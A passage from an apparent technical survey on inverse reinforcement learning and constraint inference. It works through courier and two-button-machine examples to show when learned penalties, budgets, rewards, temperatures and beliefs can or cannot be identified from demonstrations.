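Yue and colleagues do add an entropy bonus in Theorem 5.7, which concerns how much reward an agent loses by relying on a learned cost. The theorem assumes that the true cost is the same in the old and new environments and that every policy visits every permitted state with at least some minimum probability. If the loss is small with the new reward and the old transition probabilities, and the largest principal angle between the two transition laws is also small, then the loss in the new environment is small.

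The paper leaves penalties out of this discussion on the grounds that they can't guarantee safety. But the agent in the theorem maximizes r − ξc plus the entropy bonus, with ξ already set to the right value for the new environment, so it is an agent with a correctly scaled penalty. A penalty learned by the simpler method would have the same guarantee if it were rescaled in the same way. The theorem can't cover hard constraints exactly, because an entropy-regularized agent would need an infinite multiplier to obey one.

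### Turning the penalty back into a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues recommend rescaling the learned cost. They argue that it equals the constraint's cost up to a constant factor, so an engineer can use it as a constraint in a new task and compute a new multiplier there. Yue and colleagues don't test this in their experiments, because they carry the penalty over unchanged.

The recommendation solves the survey's example, because the engineer treats the state with the penalty of 1.5 as forbidden and the agent then avoids it in the new environment. Liu and colleagues object that separating the cost from the multiplier means solving the original constrained problem, which may be no easier than learning a constraint directly. This difficulty seems minor for reuse. The old multiplier does not matter, because the new task needs a new one whichever method learned the cost.

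Budgets are harder, because the engineer must also know how much cost to allow. The courier's learned cost is 0.90 per trip, which doesn't determine the limit of 75 percent. The engineer can estimate the limit from the courier's behavior. The courier incurs an average cost of 0.90 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68 per morning. If a budget is holding the courier back, it must be active, so it equals 0.68 in units of the learned cost. When the shortcut is worth 3, an agent with this ceiling would correctly take it on 75 percent of mornings. But a courier who pays a toll of 0.90 and has no ceiling would produce the same record.

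*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) had already reused a learned penalty as a constraint with a new multiplier. Its method sets the threshold to the highest penalty of any single step in the demonstrations. In simulated tasks such as carrying an object on a tray without tilting it too far, the method's success rate in new situations was up to 72 percent higher than that of the next best method. The threshold suits rules that apply at every step, such as the limit on tilting. It would fail for the courier because the step with the highest penalty in the record is a trip past the school, and the constraint would therefore allow that trip every morning.

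Learning a cost function explicitly does not determine its scale either. Yue and colleagues give an example in which a forbidden path has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8 (omitting a discount that affects both equally). A learned cost of 0.85 also rules out the path, so it fits the demonstrations. In a new environment, the agent's attempts to enter the costly cell succeed only 90 percent of the time. The path's true expected cost is then 0.9, still over the budget, but its learned expected cost is 0.765, so the agent takes the path.

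The learned cost may also differ from the true one by more than its scale, which is a harder problem. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward only up to potential shaping, and if the known part of the reward is fixed, the shaping ends up in the cost. This is harmless if only the reward changes, because with the same transitions and starting state, shaping adds the same amount to every policy's expected cost. A limit set at the demonstrator's cost therefore still permits exactly the right policies.

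It can do harm if the transitions change. Suppose the place agent on the two-button machine starts in A, with a budget of 0.5 expected discounted steps in B. As before, it presses each button half the time. The observer knows that the agent earns 1 per step in B, and looks for a cost that explains why it doesn't favor "go to B". The true cost is 1 per step in B. A cost of 0.5 per press of "go to B" fits equally well, because the two costs differ by shaping.

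The engineer then swaps the wires, so that "go to A" leads to B. An agent with the true cost and budget would still press each button half the time. If the engineer carries over the button cost as a fixed penalty, the agent presses "go to A", and so enters B, 73 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent with no penalty. Using the button cost as a constraint doesn't help either. Even without a penalty, the agent presses "go to B" less often than the ceiling allows, so the constraint has no effect and the agent enters B 62 percent of the time, which breaks the true budget. No positive multiplier could correct this, because any penalty on "go to B" makes the agent press "go to A" more often, and that button now leads to B.

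Requiring costs to be positive doesn't exclude the button cost. Hugessen and colleagues' regularizer would even favor it, since its average square over the demonstrator's steps is 0.125 in the long run, compared with 0.5 for the true cost. (They designed the regularizer for hard constraints, where the cost of permitted behavior really is zero.)

The three-level method has the same weakness, because the button cost with a multiplier of 1 solves its problem too. Yue and colleagues' own formula for the costs that fit an optimal demonstrator also contains a free shaping term. An observer can exclude the button cost by assuming that the cost depends only on the state. On this machine, that assumption leaves the true cost as the only solution up to a constant, but it would be wrong if the rule concerned the button.

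## Separating constraints from rewards when both are unknown

Suppose an observer sees the courier take the shortcut on 75 percent of mornings but knows neither the courier's tastes nor the employer's rules. Many different combinations of tastes and rules could explain this. To choose between them, the observer needs to see how the courier behaves when circumstances change.

### Why one environment can't decide

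Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that an entropy-regularized demonstrator with reward r and a budget on cost c has the same policy as an unconstrained one with reward r − ξc, for some ξ ≥ 0. A reward without a budget can therefore explain any behavior that a reward with a budget can, and no amount of data from the demonstrator's environment can distinguish the two explanations.

A short derivation shows that the ambiguity is even wider. Let r* be a reward that explains the policy without any constraint, and let r be any other reward at all. Define a cost c = r − r*, and set the budget to the demonstrator's own expected discounted total of c. A policy's return under r is then its return under r* plus its cost. No policy beats the demonstrator's on return under r* plus the entropy bonus, and no permitted policy has a higher cost. The observed behavior is therefore optimal for r under this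 budget. (If some costs come out negative, we can add a constant to all of them and raise the budget to match.)

So if the cost can be anything, behavior in one environment can't rule out any reward. The courier might dislike the shortcut, valuing it at −5, but have orders to use the main road on at most 25 percent of mornings. A multiplier of 6.10 on main-road trips would then bring the shortcut's net advantage back to 1.10 and its share to 75 percent.

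In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues give this kind of ambiguity as the reason constraint inference methods generally assume an observable reward. The main method of Zhang and colleagues, from October 2026, still assumes this, and they leave uncertainty about the reward to future work. No finite penalty exactly reproduces a hard constraint, but a severe one can make violations so rare that they are unlikely to appear in the observed demonstrations.

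### Changing the reward by a known amount

Suppose customers start paying a bonus for early deliveries, which raises the value of the shortcut from 2 to 3. As calculated earlier, a courier with a fixed penalty of 0.90 per trip would then take it on 89 percent of mornings instead of 75, while one with a 75 percent limit would not change. An observer would need about 58 mornings with the bonus and 58 without it to tell these predictions apart at two standard errors.

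The observer has to know the size of the bonus but not the original value of the shortcut, because both predictions depend only on the change. However, a courier who hasn't heard about the bonus would also stay at 75 percent. Making the shortcut less valuable would distinguish this courier from one with a limit:

| Change in the shortcut's value | Share with a 75% limit | Share with a penalty of 0.90 | Share if the courier hasn't noticed |
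|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 75% | 89% | 75% |
| −0.5 | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| −2 | 50% | 29% | 75% |

With a limit, the share starts to fall only when the cut exceeds the multiplier, 0.90. Beyond that point the limit is inactive, and the observer can calculate the shortcut's value in the usual way. If the share is 50 percent after a cut of 2, the shortcut is now worth 0, so it was worth 2 before. Raising the reward can reveal that a limit exists, but the observer must lower the reward by more than the multiplier to learn how much the courier wanted to exceed the limit.

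If the observer doesn't know how the reward changed, both explanations remain possible. A share that stays at 75 percent could come from a limit, or from a courier with a fixed penalty whose tastes haven't changed. A rise to 89 percent could mean that the courier has no limit and has come to like the shortcut more, or that a limit of 89 percent was inactive at first. In general, Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues gives an unconstrained reward that explains the behavior in each task separately, so behavior in tasks with unknown rewards can never prove that a constraint exists.

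Observing several demonstrators can make a limit much more plausible. If ten couriers with different vans and customers all take the shortcut on 75 percent of mornings, an observer who denies the limit must suppose that all ten happen to have the same net value for the shortcut, 1.10. With the limit, their values could differ, as long as each is at least 1.10. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the observer expects tastes to vary.

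### A hidden budget in two environments

Changing the transitions instead of the reward gives mixed results. The argument in this subsection is derived from the theorems of Cao and colleagues and of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, not taken from a cited result.

Suppose an entropy-regularized demonstrator has the same reward r, cost c and budget b in two environments. It behaves like an unconstrained demonstrator with reward r − ξ₁c in the first and r − ξ₂c in the second. The multipliers ξ₁ and ξ₂ usually differ because the budget is harder to stay within in some environments than in others, so the two policies usually come from different penalized rewards.

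An observer who doesn't suspect a budget will look for a single reward that fits both policies. Each policy determines its penalized reward up to potential shaping, so a shared reward exists exactly when some functions w and w̃ satisfy

(ξ₁ − ξ₂) c(s,a) = ( w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] ) − ( w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)] )

for every state and action. If they don't exist, the observer's equations have no solution, which is a sign that something is wrong. If they do, the equations have an exact solution, but it is generally the wrong reward. If the multipliers happen to be equal, r − ξc fits both policies and the observer has no reason to doubt it.

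The two-button machine can illustrate a wrong solution. As in the earlier example, the place agent starts in A with a budget of 0.5 expected discounted steps in B, so on the original machine the multiplier is 1 and the agent presses each button half the time. On a second machine, "go to B" works only half the time and otherwise leads to A. The agent then presses "go to B" 56 percent of the time but spends only 0.28 expected discounted steps in B, so the budget is inactive and the multiplier is 0.

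As before, let g be the extra reward for pressing "go to B" and x the extra reward for being in B. The observer solves g + 0.5x = 0 for the original machine and g + 0.25x = 0.25 for the unreliable one, gets g = 0.5 and x = −1, and concludes that the agent likes the button and dislikes B. The true values are g = 0 and x = 1, so the agent actually likes B and doesn't care about the button.

A third environment exposes the mistake:

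| Machine | Multiplier | Actual share of "go to B" presses | Share predicted from the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Unreliable button | 0 | 56% | 56% |
| Buttons swapped | 1 | 50% | 73% |

Comparing two environments can reveal some budgets. Suppose the budget instead limits how often the agent presses "go to B" while it is already in B. With a limit of 0.166 expected discounted presses, the multiplier is 1 on the original machine, where the agent presses "go to B" 57 percent of the time in A and 33 percent in B. On the unreliable machine, the limit is inactive and the agent presses "go to B" 56 percent of the time in both states. Each button leads to the same places from either state, so under a fixed reward the log-odds of pressing "go to B" would differ between A and B by the same amount on both machines. The difference is 1 on the original machine and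 0 on the unreliable one, so no single reward fits both. This doesn't prove there is a budget, because a change in the agent's tastes could have the same effect.

With n states and k actions, the shaping terms of two environments together span at most 2n − 1 of the nk dimensions of possible costs. If the multipliers differ, the equations would therefore almost always have no solution for a cost picked at random. But many real rules limit time spent in particular states, so their costs depend only on the state. For these costs, the equations always have a solution if only the discount factor differs between the environments. Setting w̃ = γw/γ̃ in the equation above cancels the two expectations and leaves w(s)(1 − γ/γ̃), which can equal any function of the state.

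An observer who suspects a budget can look for environments where it is inactive. Behavior in two such environments determines the reward up to a constant if the pair is value-distinguishing, meaning that only constant shaping terms go undetected in both. Behavior in a third environment, where the budget is active, then reveals the penalty ξc up to shaping. The observer can also check whether the demonstrator's expected cost is the same wherever the budget seems to be active, and no higher elsewhere.

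Hard constraints are easier to handle because they have no multiplier. A forbidden action has probability zero in every environment, and the remaining actions still satisfy the two-environment equations with the true reward. The observer can therefore drop every action that the demonstrator never takes in one environment or the other, and solve the remaining equations. If these still meet the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues, they fix the reward of the remaining actions up to a constant, but the reward of the forbidden actions stays unknown. This method requires enough data to distinguish actions with zero probability from rare ones. It also doesn't reveal the rule because, as Qadri and colleagues showed, a demonstrator also avoids states from which breaking the rule is inevitable, and which states those are depends on the transitions.

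### Several tasks with known rewards

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) learns one constraint from many tasks. It assumes that the observer knows each task's reward and that all tasks have the same transitions. Like the method of Anwar and colleagues, its algorithm alternates between training policies and updating the constraint, but it trains one policy per task and pools data from all tasks for each update. Each task has its own multiplier, so the method can represent a budget that is harder to stay within in some tasks than in others.

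The method doesn't depend on entropy-regularized demonstrators. Its guarantee for new tasks requires only that the demonstrators satisfy the constraint on average, not that they are optimal. If tasks are drawn at random from some population, the learned constraint leads to policies that, on average over new tasks, are nearly as safe and rewarding as the demonstrators'. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

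To identify the constraint itself, Kim and colleagues require nk different optimal demonstrators, all held back by the constraint and none equivalent to a mixture of the others. They conclude that these fix the cost up to scale, which is too optimistic. The shares in an occupancy measure always sum to one, so adding a constant to the cost never changes how demonstrators compare. In the discounted setting of the earlier sections, the flow equations let occupancy measures vary in only n(k−1) independent directions. That many such demonstrators are enough to fix the cost, but only up to scale and potential shaping. On the two-button machine, therefore, no number of tasks could distinguish a cost of 1 per step in B from a cost of 0.5 per press of "go to B".

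Kim and colleagues' main experiment used a four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could pass through for a penalty. The demonstrations covered ten tasks with different start and goal positions. The researchers checked the learned constraint in each cell of a 10-by-10 grid. A constraint learned from one task marked 15 open cells as walls, which would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging ten constraints, each learned from a single task, misclassified 16 cells. The constraint learned from all ten tasks together matched the true walls in every cell.

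The joint constraint did better because robots with different goals cross different parts of the maze, so fewer open cells go unvisited. But more tasks don't help with states from which failure is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues, who used this algorithm in their experiments, note that their result holds unchanged for several tasks with the same dynamics.

### Safe behavior without known rewards

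In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer constraints without trying to explain the demonstrators' behavior. They observe demonstrators with different unknown rewards and the same unknown budgets, and assume that each cost is a weighted sum of known features. Their method, CoCoRL, represents each demonstrator by its expected discounted total of every feature. It then permits any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals (a point in their convex hull).

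Every permitted policy is safe because costs are linear in the features, which makes the policy's cost a weighted average of the demonstrators' costs, none of which exceeds the budget. The proof requires that the demonstrators are safe and that the observer knows their feature totals exactly, but it assumes nothing about why they behave as they do. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because the true rules might permit only the convex hull.

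Suppose one courier takes the shortcut on 40 percent of mornings and another on 75 percent. CoCoRL then permits any share from 40 to 75 percent. A new courier who values the shortcut at 3 would take it on 75 percent of mornings, which is correct if the limit is 75 percent. But a courier who values it at −1 and would prefer to take it on 27 percent of mornings has to take it on 40 percent, because the observer can't rule out a minimum. The method therefore identifies a set of safe policies without identifying the rewards or the constraint.

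Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only replay what the demonstrators did and might do very badly on a new task. The objection is correct when the features record the time spent on every state-action pair. With coarser features, such as average speed and distance to other cars, many policies that nobody demonstrated can have feature totals inside the hull.

Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull eventually becomes large enough for new tasks if the demonstrators are optimal and their rewards are linear in the features. They extend this to a Boltzmann model in which each demonstrator draws a whole policy at random, with better policies more likely, and sticks to it. This differs from the entropy-regularized model, whose demonstrators may never fill the permitted set. If couriers value the shortcut at anything from −2 to 2, their shares range from 12 to 75 percent, and the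 method would never let a new courier go below 12 percent, though the safety guarantee would still hold.

### Why a shared penalty fails

Lindner and colleagues also prove that inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee safety. In their example, an agent may take each of two actions at most half the time, so it must choose each with probability one half. Inverse reinforcement learning has to give both actions the same reward to make this policy optimal, but then policies that violate the constraint are optimal too. The proof applies only to agents without an entropy bonus, because with equal rewards the bonus would make the even split the only optimal policy.

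The second result applies to both kinds of agent. Suppose two agents face the same two limits, which force each to choose between two actions with equal probability. One agent values the actions equally, and the other values the second action 1 more than the first. A penalty that explains the first agent's behavior must be the same for both actions, while one that explains the second agent's behavior must be 1 higher for the second action. No shared penalty explains both, even if the observer knows both rewards.

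Kim and colleagues respond that this impossibility result doesn't apply to their method, because it scales the learned cost separately for each task. A cost of 1 on the second action, with a multiplier of 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second, explains both agents. But a third agent that prefers the first action would need a penalty on that action, which no positive multiple of the same cost can provide. Separate multipliers therefore solve the problem when there is one budget, but not in this example, which has two.

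Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning in 10-by-10 gridworlds with limits on visits to certain cells. One version was given the demonstrators' rewards and learned only a shared penalty. The policies from all three versions violated the limits, while CoCoRL's policies satisfied them, even with new goals or different transition probabilities. The same limit on feature totals still applies when the transitions change, but the penalty needed to enforce it changes.

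Another experiment used a driving simulator in which a car approaches a four-way intersection. The simulated demonstrators had different destinations and preferences about speed and heading, but shared rules such as obeying speed limits and keeping their distance from other cars. In one test the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the learner then had to drive straight on. In another, the learner faced much more aggressive drivers than the demonstrators had.

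CoCoRL kept violations low in all the tests, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high returns. Violations were low partly because the car defaulted to stopping before the intersection, which earned nothing, when the search found no policy inside the hull. Inverse reinforcement learning earned decent returns and usually avoided crashes, which lowered the reward as well as violating a constraint, but it often ignored rules that conflicted with the reward, such as the speed limit. Violations were much more frequent when the learned penalty was applied to a new task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the penalty was no longer the right size, as happens with the courier's fixed penalty.

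### Groups with different preferences

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to learn both the rewards and the constraints. They assume that the demonstrators belong to a known number of groups, each with its own reward, and that all groups obey the same hard constraints. The observer doesn't know which group a demonstration comes from. Each group's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and its members follow the trajectory model at a temperature of 1. In the experiments' deterministic grids, this behavior matches that of entropy-regularized demonstrators without discounting.

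The algorithm repeats three steps. It estimates how likely each demonstration is to come from each group, adjusts the groups' weights to fit the demonstrations assigned to them, and then greedily adds the forbidden states that most improve the fit. Only states that appear in no demonstration can be forbidden.

In the main experiment, one group liked walking on grass and the other on rocks, and neither could enter water. From 10 unlabeled demonstrations per group, the algorithm learned which terrain each group liked and correctly marked the water as forbidden. It also marked some ordinary squares that nobody had visited.

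This result doesn't show that the method can separate a ban from a dislike, because the algorithm also gave water a negative weight for both groups. No demonstration enters water, so lowering this weight always improves the fit as long as the model still permits any water square. If the algorithm kept adjusting the weights before adding constraints, the penalty on water would grow without limit, and a ban would then improve the fit by almost nothing. The algorithm therefore divides the avoidance between ban and dislike according to how far it adjusts the weights first, not according to the demonstrations.

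The experiment is an especially hard case because the forbidden squares are exactly those with a particular feature. If only part of the grass were fenced off instead, the observer could learn from the open part how much the first group likes grass, and then notice that even this group never enters the fenced part. A reward that gives all grass the same value couldn't explain this. In the courier example, the factory shortcut similarly revealed the value of a minute where no limit applied.

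Modeling the two groups separately made little difference to how well the algorithm found the constraints. Over 50 repetitions, it found 95.5 percent of the forbidden states when it modeled two groups and 93.5 percent when it modeled one. About 87 percent of the states it marked were forbidden with the two-group model, and about 86 percent with the one-group model. In this grid, the algorithm could find most of the forbidden states without distinguishing the groups' rewards, because the water lay where both groups would otherwise have walked.

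## Finite data and wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

Most of the results so far assume an entropy-regularized demonstrator with a known temperature, a known discount factor and correct beliefs about where its actions lead. An observer can hardly test these assumptions from behavior in a single environment. The formula of Cao and colleagues produces a reward for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, whatever temperature, discount factor and transition probabilities the observer uses. If those inputs are wrong, the reward will also be wrong but will still fit the behavior perfectly.

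### Temperature and scale

Suppose we multiply every reward and the temperature by the same positive number k. If V solved the old soft Bellman equation, kV solves the new one, because

kβ log Σ exp( kQ / kβ ) = k · β log Σ exp( Q / β )

Multiplying the rewards, penalties and β by the same factor leaves Q/β unchanged, and so every choice probability. This is true in every environment, so watching the demonstrator in more of them doesn't help. For example, a limit might hold two couriers to taking a shortcut 75 percent of the time. If one values the shortcut at 2 with β = 1 and the other values it at 20 with β = 10, the multiplier, which is the equivalent penalty on the shortcut, is 0.90 for the first and 9.0 for the second. The observer can learn that the penalty is 45 percent of the shortcut's value, but not how large either is.

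A known change in the reward lets us determine the reward's scale. Suppose there is no limit and customers add a bonus of 1 for using the shortcut, which raises the log-odds of using it by 1/β. If the courier's share of shortcut mornings rises from 88 to 95 percent, β is 1 and the shortcut was worth 2 before the bonus. If the share rises only to 92 percent, β is 2 and the shortcut was worth 4.

When the reward is known and the temperature is not, more than the scale is at stake. Suppose an observer knows that the shortcut is worth 2 and sees the courier take it on 75 percent of mornings. The net value that explains this share is β log 3, and the penalty is whatever remains:

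| Assumed β | Net value of the shortcut | Inferred penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 1.82 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.30 | −1.30 |

At β = 3 the penalty has become an attraction to the school. The same problem affects evidence from missing actions. If the courier's true temperature is 0.5, an open road worth 2 less than its rival has about a 40 percent chance of going unused for 50 mornings in a row. An observer who assumes β = 1 calculates that chance as 0.2 percent, and will probably conclude that the road is closed.

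Temperatures that differ between environments can also mislead the observer. Suppose the place agent on the two-button machine has β = 1 before the engineer swaps the wires and β = 2 afterwards, perhaps because the new wiring confuses it. Its log-odds of pressing "go to B" are 0.5 before the swap and −0.25 after. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout still gets an exact solution, but it assigns a reward of 0.125 to pressing "go to B" and 0.75 to being in B, when the true rewards are 0 and 1.

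Whether the temperature should stay the same depends on what it represents. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel behavior, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out that different readings of the entropy term, such as unobserved influences or limited precision, lead to different predictions about changed conditions. For instance, a better navigation app might make an imprecise courier more consistent, but it wouldn't remove a courier's daily changes of taste.

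### A regularizer that allows zeros

The entropy bonus is itself an assumption. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much depends on it in their Example 4.8, which has two actions worth 0 and 2 and no constraint. In place of the entropy bonus, the demonstrator pays half the sum of the squared probabilities. It therefore chooses the probability p of the better action to maximize

2p − ½ ( p² + (1 − p)² )

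The slope of this expression is 3 − 2p, which is still 1 when p reaches 1. The demonstrator always takes the better action, and the other has a probability of exactly zero. Repeating the calculation for other gaps between the two rewards gives this comparison:

| Gap | Better action, entropy | Better action, squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 75% |
| 1 | 73% | 100% |
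| 2 | 88% | 100% |

An observer of the entropy-regularized demonstrator can work out the reward gap exactly, but with the squared regularizer, every gap of 1 or more produces the same behavior. Once an action's probability reaches zero, lowering its reward further doesn't change the behavior. The lower limit of zero on each probability acts like an active budget, adding one unknown for each unused action.

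A true probability of zero also means different things under the two regularizers. Under entropy regularization, no finite penalty can produce one. Under the squared regularizer, an action with zero probability may be worse by only 1. This is because the entropy bonus rises infinitely steeply near zero, while the slope of the squared regularizer is finite, so a moderate disadvantage outweighs it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the demonstrator never has such zeros if the regularizer's slope becomes infinite at the edge of the permitted set. Entropy meets this condition, but the sparse Tsallis entropy that some inverse reinforcement learning methods use does not.

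An observer can't identify the regularizer from a single share, since a courier who takes the shortcut on 75 percent of mornings fits a reward gap of 1.10 under entropy and 0.5 under the squared regularizer. A known bonus of 0.5 for taking the shortcut would distinguish the two, because the share would rise to 83 percent under entropy and 100 percent under the squared regularizer. If the weight on the regularizer is also unknown, the observer needs at least two bonuses, one to find the weight and another to test the regularizer's shape.

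### How wrong the model can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate ask when an observer with the wrong model of the demonstrator still draws the right conclusion. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one also requires it to rank all other policies in the same order.

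Under the weaker standard, an observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality still infers the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator gives every action some probability and its most probable actions in each state are the optimal ones. The probabilities can otherwise follow any pattern. An observer who instead assumes perfect optimality treats every action the demonstrator takes as optimal, so a single mistake by the demonstrator changes the conclusion.

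Under the stricter standard, the entropy-regularized model is robust to only one error, a wrong temperature. Two rewards rank all policies identically only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from shaping and redistribution across next states, neither of which affects an entropy-regularized policy. So if the observer's inferred reward ranks policies correctly, the demonstrator must behave like an entropy-regularized agent with a positive multiple of its true reward. Such an agent behaves the same as one with the true reward and a different temperature.

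Confusing the two most popular models is enough to fail even the weaker standard. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the road to the fork only half the time. An observer who assumes the driver is entropy-regularized therefore concludes that routes 1 and 2 are each worse than route 3 by β log 2, and that only route 3 is optimal.

The standard models also can't compensate for a wrong discount factor, because of potential shaping. Suppose the place agent discounts at 0.5 but the observer assumes 0.9. With g and x again as the rewards for pressing "go to B" and for being in B, the observer accepts any reward with g + 0.9x = 0.5, including x = 10 and g = −8.5. With the true discount factor, that reward makes the log-odds of pressing "go to B" equal to −8.5 + 5 = −3.5, so the best policy is to press the other button every time. The observer can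 still predict the agent's presses by using 0.9 consistently. The error appears when a planner uses the learned reward with the correct discount factor. Errors in the transition probabilities cause similar problems through redistribution, if the reward can depend on the next state.

These results classify models as robust or not robust. Skalse and Abate, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measure how large the error in the reward can be, and find that even very mild misspecification can make it very large. This can happen when a courier is nearly indifferent to the shortcut. A courier who values it at 0.01 takes it on 50.25 percent of mornings, and one who values it at −0.01 takes it on 49.75 percent. The two couriers have opposite preferences, but a tiny departure from the assumed model can turn one share into the other.

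How much this matters depends on how the reward is used. At this junction, choosing the wrong road reduces reward by 0.01 per morning. But behavior can also be nearly uniform because the demonstrator has little control over what happens. In an earlier example of this kind, confusing two demonstrators with opposite rewards lost almost a third of the achievable return in a new environment.

### Preferences or irrationality

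*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who assumes no demonstrator model and hopes to learn one along with the reward. The paper calls this model a planner, which can be any rule that turns a reward into behavior. Every reward then fits every behavior, because some planner ignores the reward and produces exactly that behavior.

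A natural response is to prefer the simplest combination of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this doesn't help, because some absurd combinations are almost as simple as the simplest one that fits:

- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the demonstrator does
- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that does as badly as possible, with a penalty for doing exactly what the demonstrator does

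Each requires little more than a description of the behavior. A sensible account of a person would describe their preferences and biases separately, which is likely to take longer, so favoring simpler accounts may even count against the sensible one.

A combination similar to the last one also arises with entropy-regularized demonstrators. Maximizing r + βH is the same as minimizing −r − βH. A courier who loves the shortcut and seeks what it loves therefore acts the same in every environment as one who hates the shortcut and seeks what it hates. The multi-environment theorems don't exclude the second courier, so the observer excludes it by assuming that the demonstrator tries to get more reward rather than less.

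One reply is that the observer can experiment. If customers pay a bonus for using the shortcut, the sensible courier uses it more and the perverse one uses it less. But this works only if both couriers value money, which is itself a claim about their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann anticipate such replies. They conclude that the observer needs some "normative" assumptions that observation alone can't supply, but they leave open that a few simple ones might be enough.

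The other reply is practical. An analyst can assume a model and test its predictions against data not used to estimate it. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), who estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behavior would change. Such a success can't rule out the perverse planner, which would have made the same predictions. But it is evidence against models that wrongly predict how strongly people respond, and those are the errors that matter to someone setting a tax or subsidy.

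### Mistaken beliefs

A demonstrator may avoid a place because it is wrong about how to get there or what will happen on the way. Suppose the shortcut is worth 2 to the courier, who believes that roadworks block it one morning in five, with a loss of 10 each time. The roadworks are actually over. The courier values the shortcut at 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 0 and takes it on half of all mornings. An observer who assumes the courier's beliefs are correct will infer a penalty of 2 for passing the school. If the courier learns that the roadworks are over, the share rises to 88 percent and the observer no longer infers a penalty. A courier who believed that the street was closed would never use it, and would look like one who obeys a rule.

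Tran and colleagues discuss a similar case, a traveler who bypasses a toll road. The traveler may be sensitive to price, need to reach a school by a deadline, lack a suitable vehicle or have incomplete information. Other drivers may have congested the road, or the GPS record may have a gap. An unrestricted reward can fit the recorded route whichever of these six explanations is true.

Rawat and Rust treat the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor as one unknown structure behind the policy. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 rewards, 450 independent belief probabilities and one discount factor, but the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers. Any policy that gives every action positive probability is consistent with any set of beliefs, because the formula of Cao and colleagues gives a reward that explains the policy under each set. The trivial reward β log π(a|s) explains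 the policy under all beliefs, since it makes every state equally valuable.

Economists usually close this gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The analyst can then estimate those beliefs from recorded outcomes. Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that, under this assumption and some restrictions on the reward, the analyst can identify even the discount factor. Rawat and Rust warn that "model-free" methods, which never estimate transition probabilities, also rely on this assumption. These methods learn from recorded transitions, so they implicitly assume that the demonstrator's expectations matched the record.

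When the reward is known, researchers can instead infer the demonstrator's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), in which the server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given this reward, the researchers could infer what servers believe about how serve direction affects their chances. They attribute the servers' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs.

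Knowing the reward is not enough to identify the agent's beliefs, which is why the tennis study also restricted their form. In the two-button machine, suppose an observer knows the place agent's reward and measures log-odds of 0.3 for "go to B" in both states, where full trust in the buttons would give 0.5. If the agent trusts "go to A" completely, it must think that "go to B" works 60 percent of the time. If the agent might distrust both buttons, the observer learns only that it thinks "go to B" is 60 percentage points more likely than "go to A" to lead to B.

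When neither the reward nor the beliefs are known, researchers make other structural assumptions. Hoiles and colleagues (2020) assume that agents choose how much information to acquire given the cost of attention, and they recover that cost together with the reward. Rawat and Rust nevertheless find relatively little work on whether people choose badly because they can't optimize or because their beliefs are wrong. The distinction is easy to test for the courier, since correct information changes the behavior of a misinformed courier but not a careless one.

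### Rare actions in a finite record

Suppose now that every assumption is right and the record is the only limitation. The reward depends on the logarithms of the action probabilities, and logarithms are hardest to estimate for rare actions. At a junction with two roads, an observer who counts N mornings estimates the gap between the roads with a standard error of about β/√(N p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the worse road. For 1,000 mornings at β = 1:

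| True gap | Expected uses of the worse road | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 119 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1.05 |

The last figure is only nominal, because with a gap of 7 the worse road never appears in 40 percent of such records, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite. Telling a constraint from a penalty depends on these rare actions, and the number of visits needed to test for a penalty grows exponentially with its size, as calculated earlier.

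Two recent papers prove how quickly estimates improve with more data, and both measure error in ways that give rare actions little weight. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the policy and then converts it into a reward. Because shaping leaves many rewards that fit, the paper selects the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. Its bounds apply to the error in this selected reward, which need not be the true one. On the two-button machine, the selected reward gives 0.4 for pressing "go to B" and 0.2 for being in B, up to a constant, which matches neither the place agent's reward nor the button agent's. After the swap, an agent with this reward would press "go to B" 57 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the place agent and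 62 percent for the button agent.

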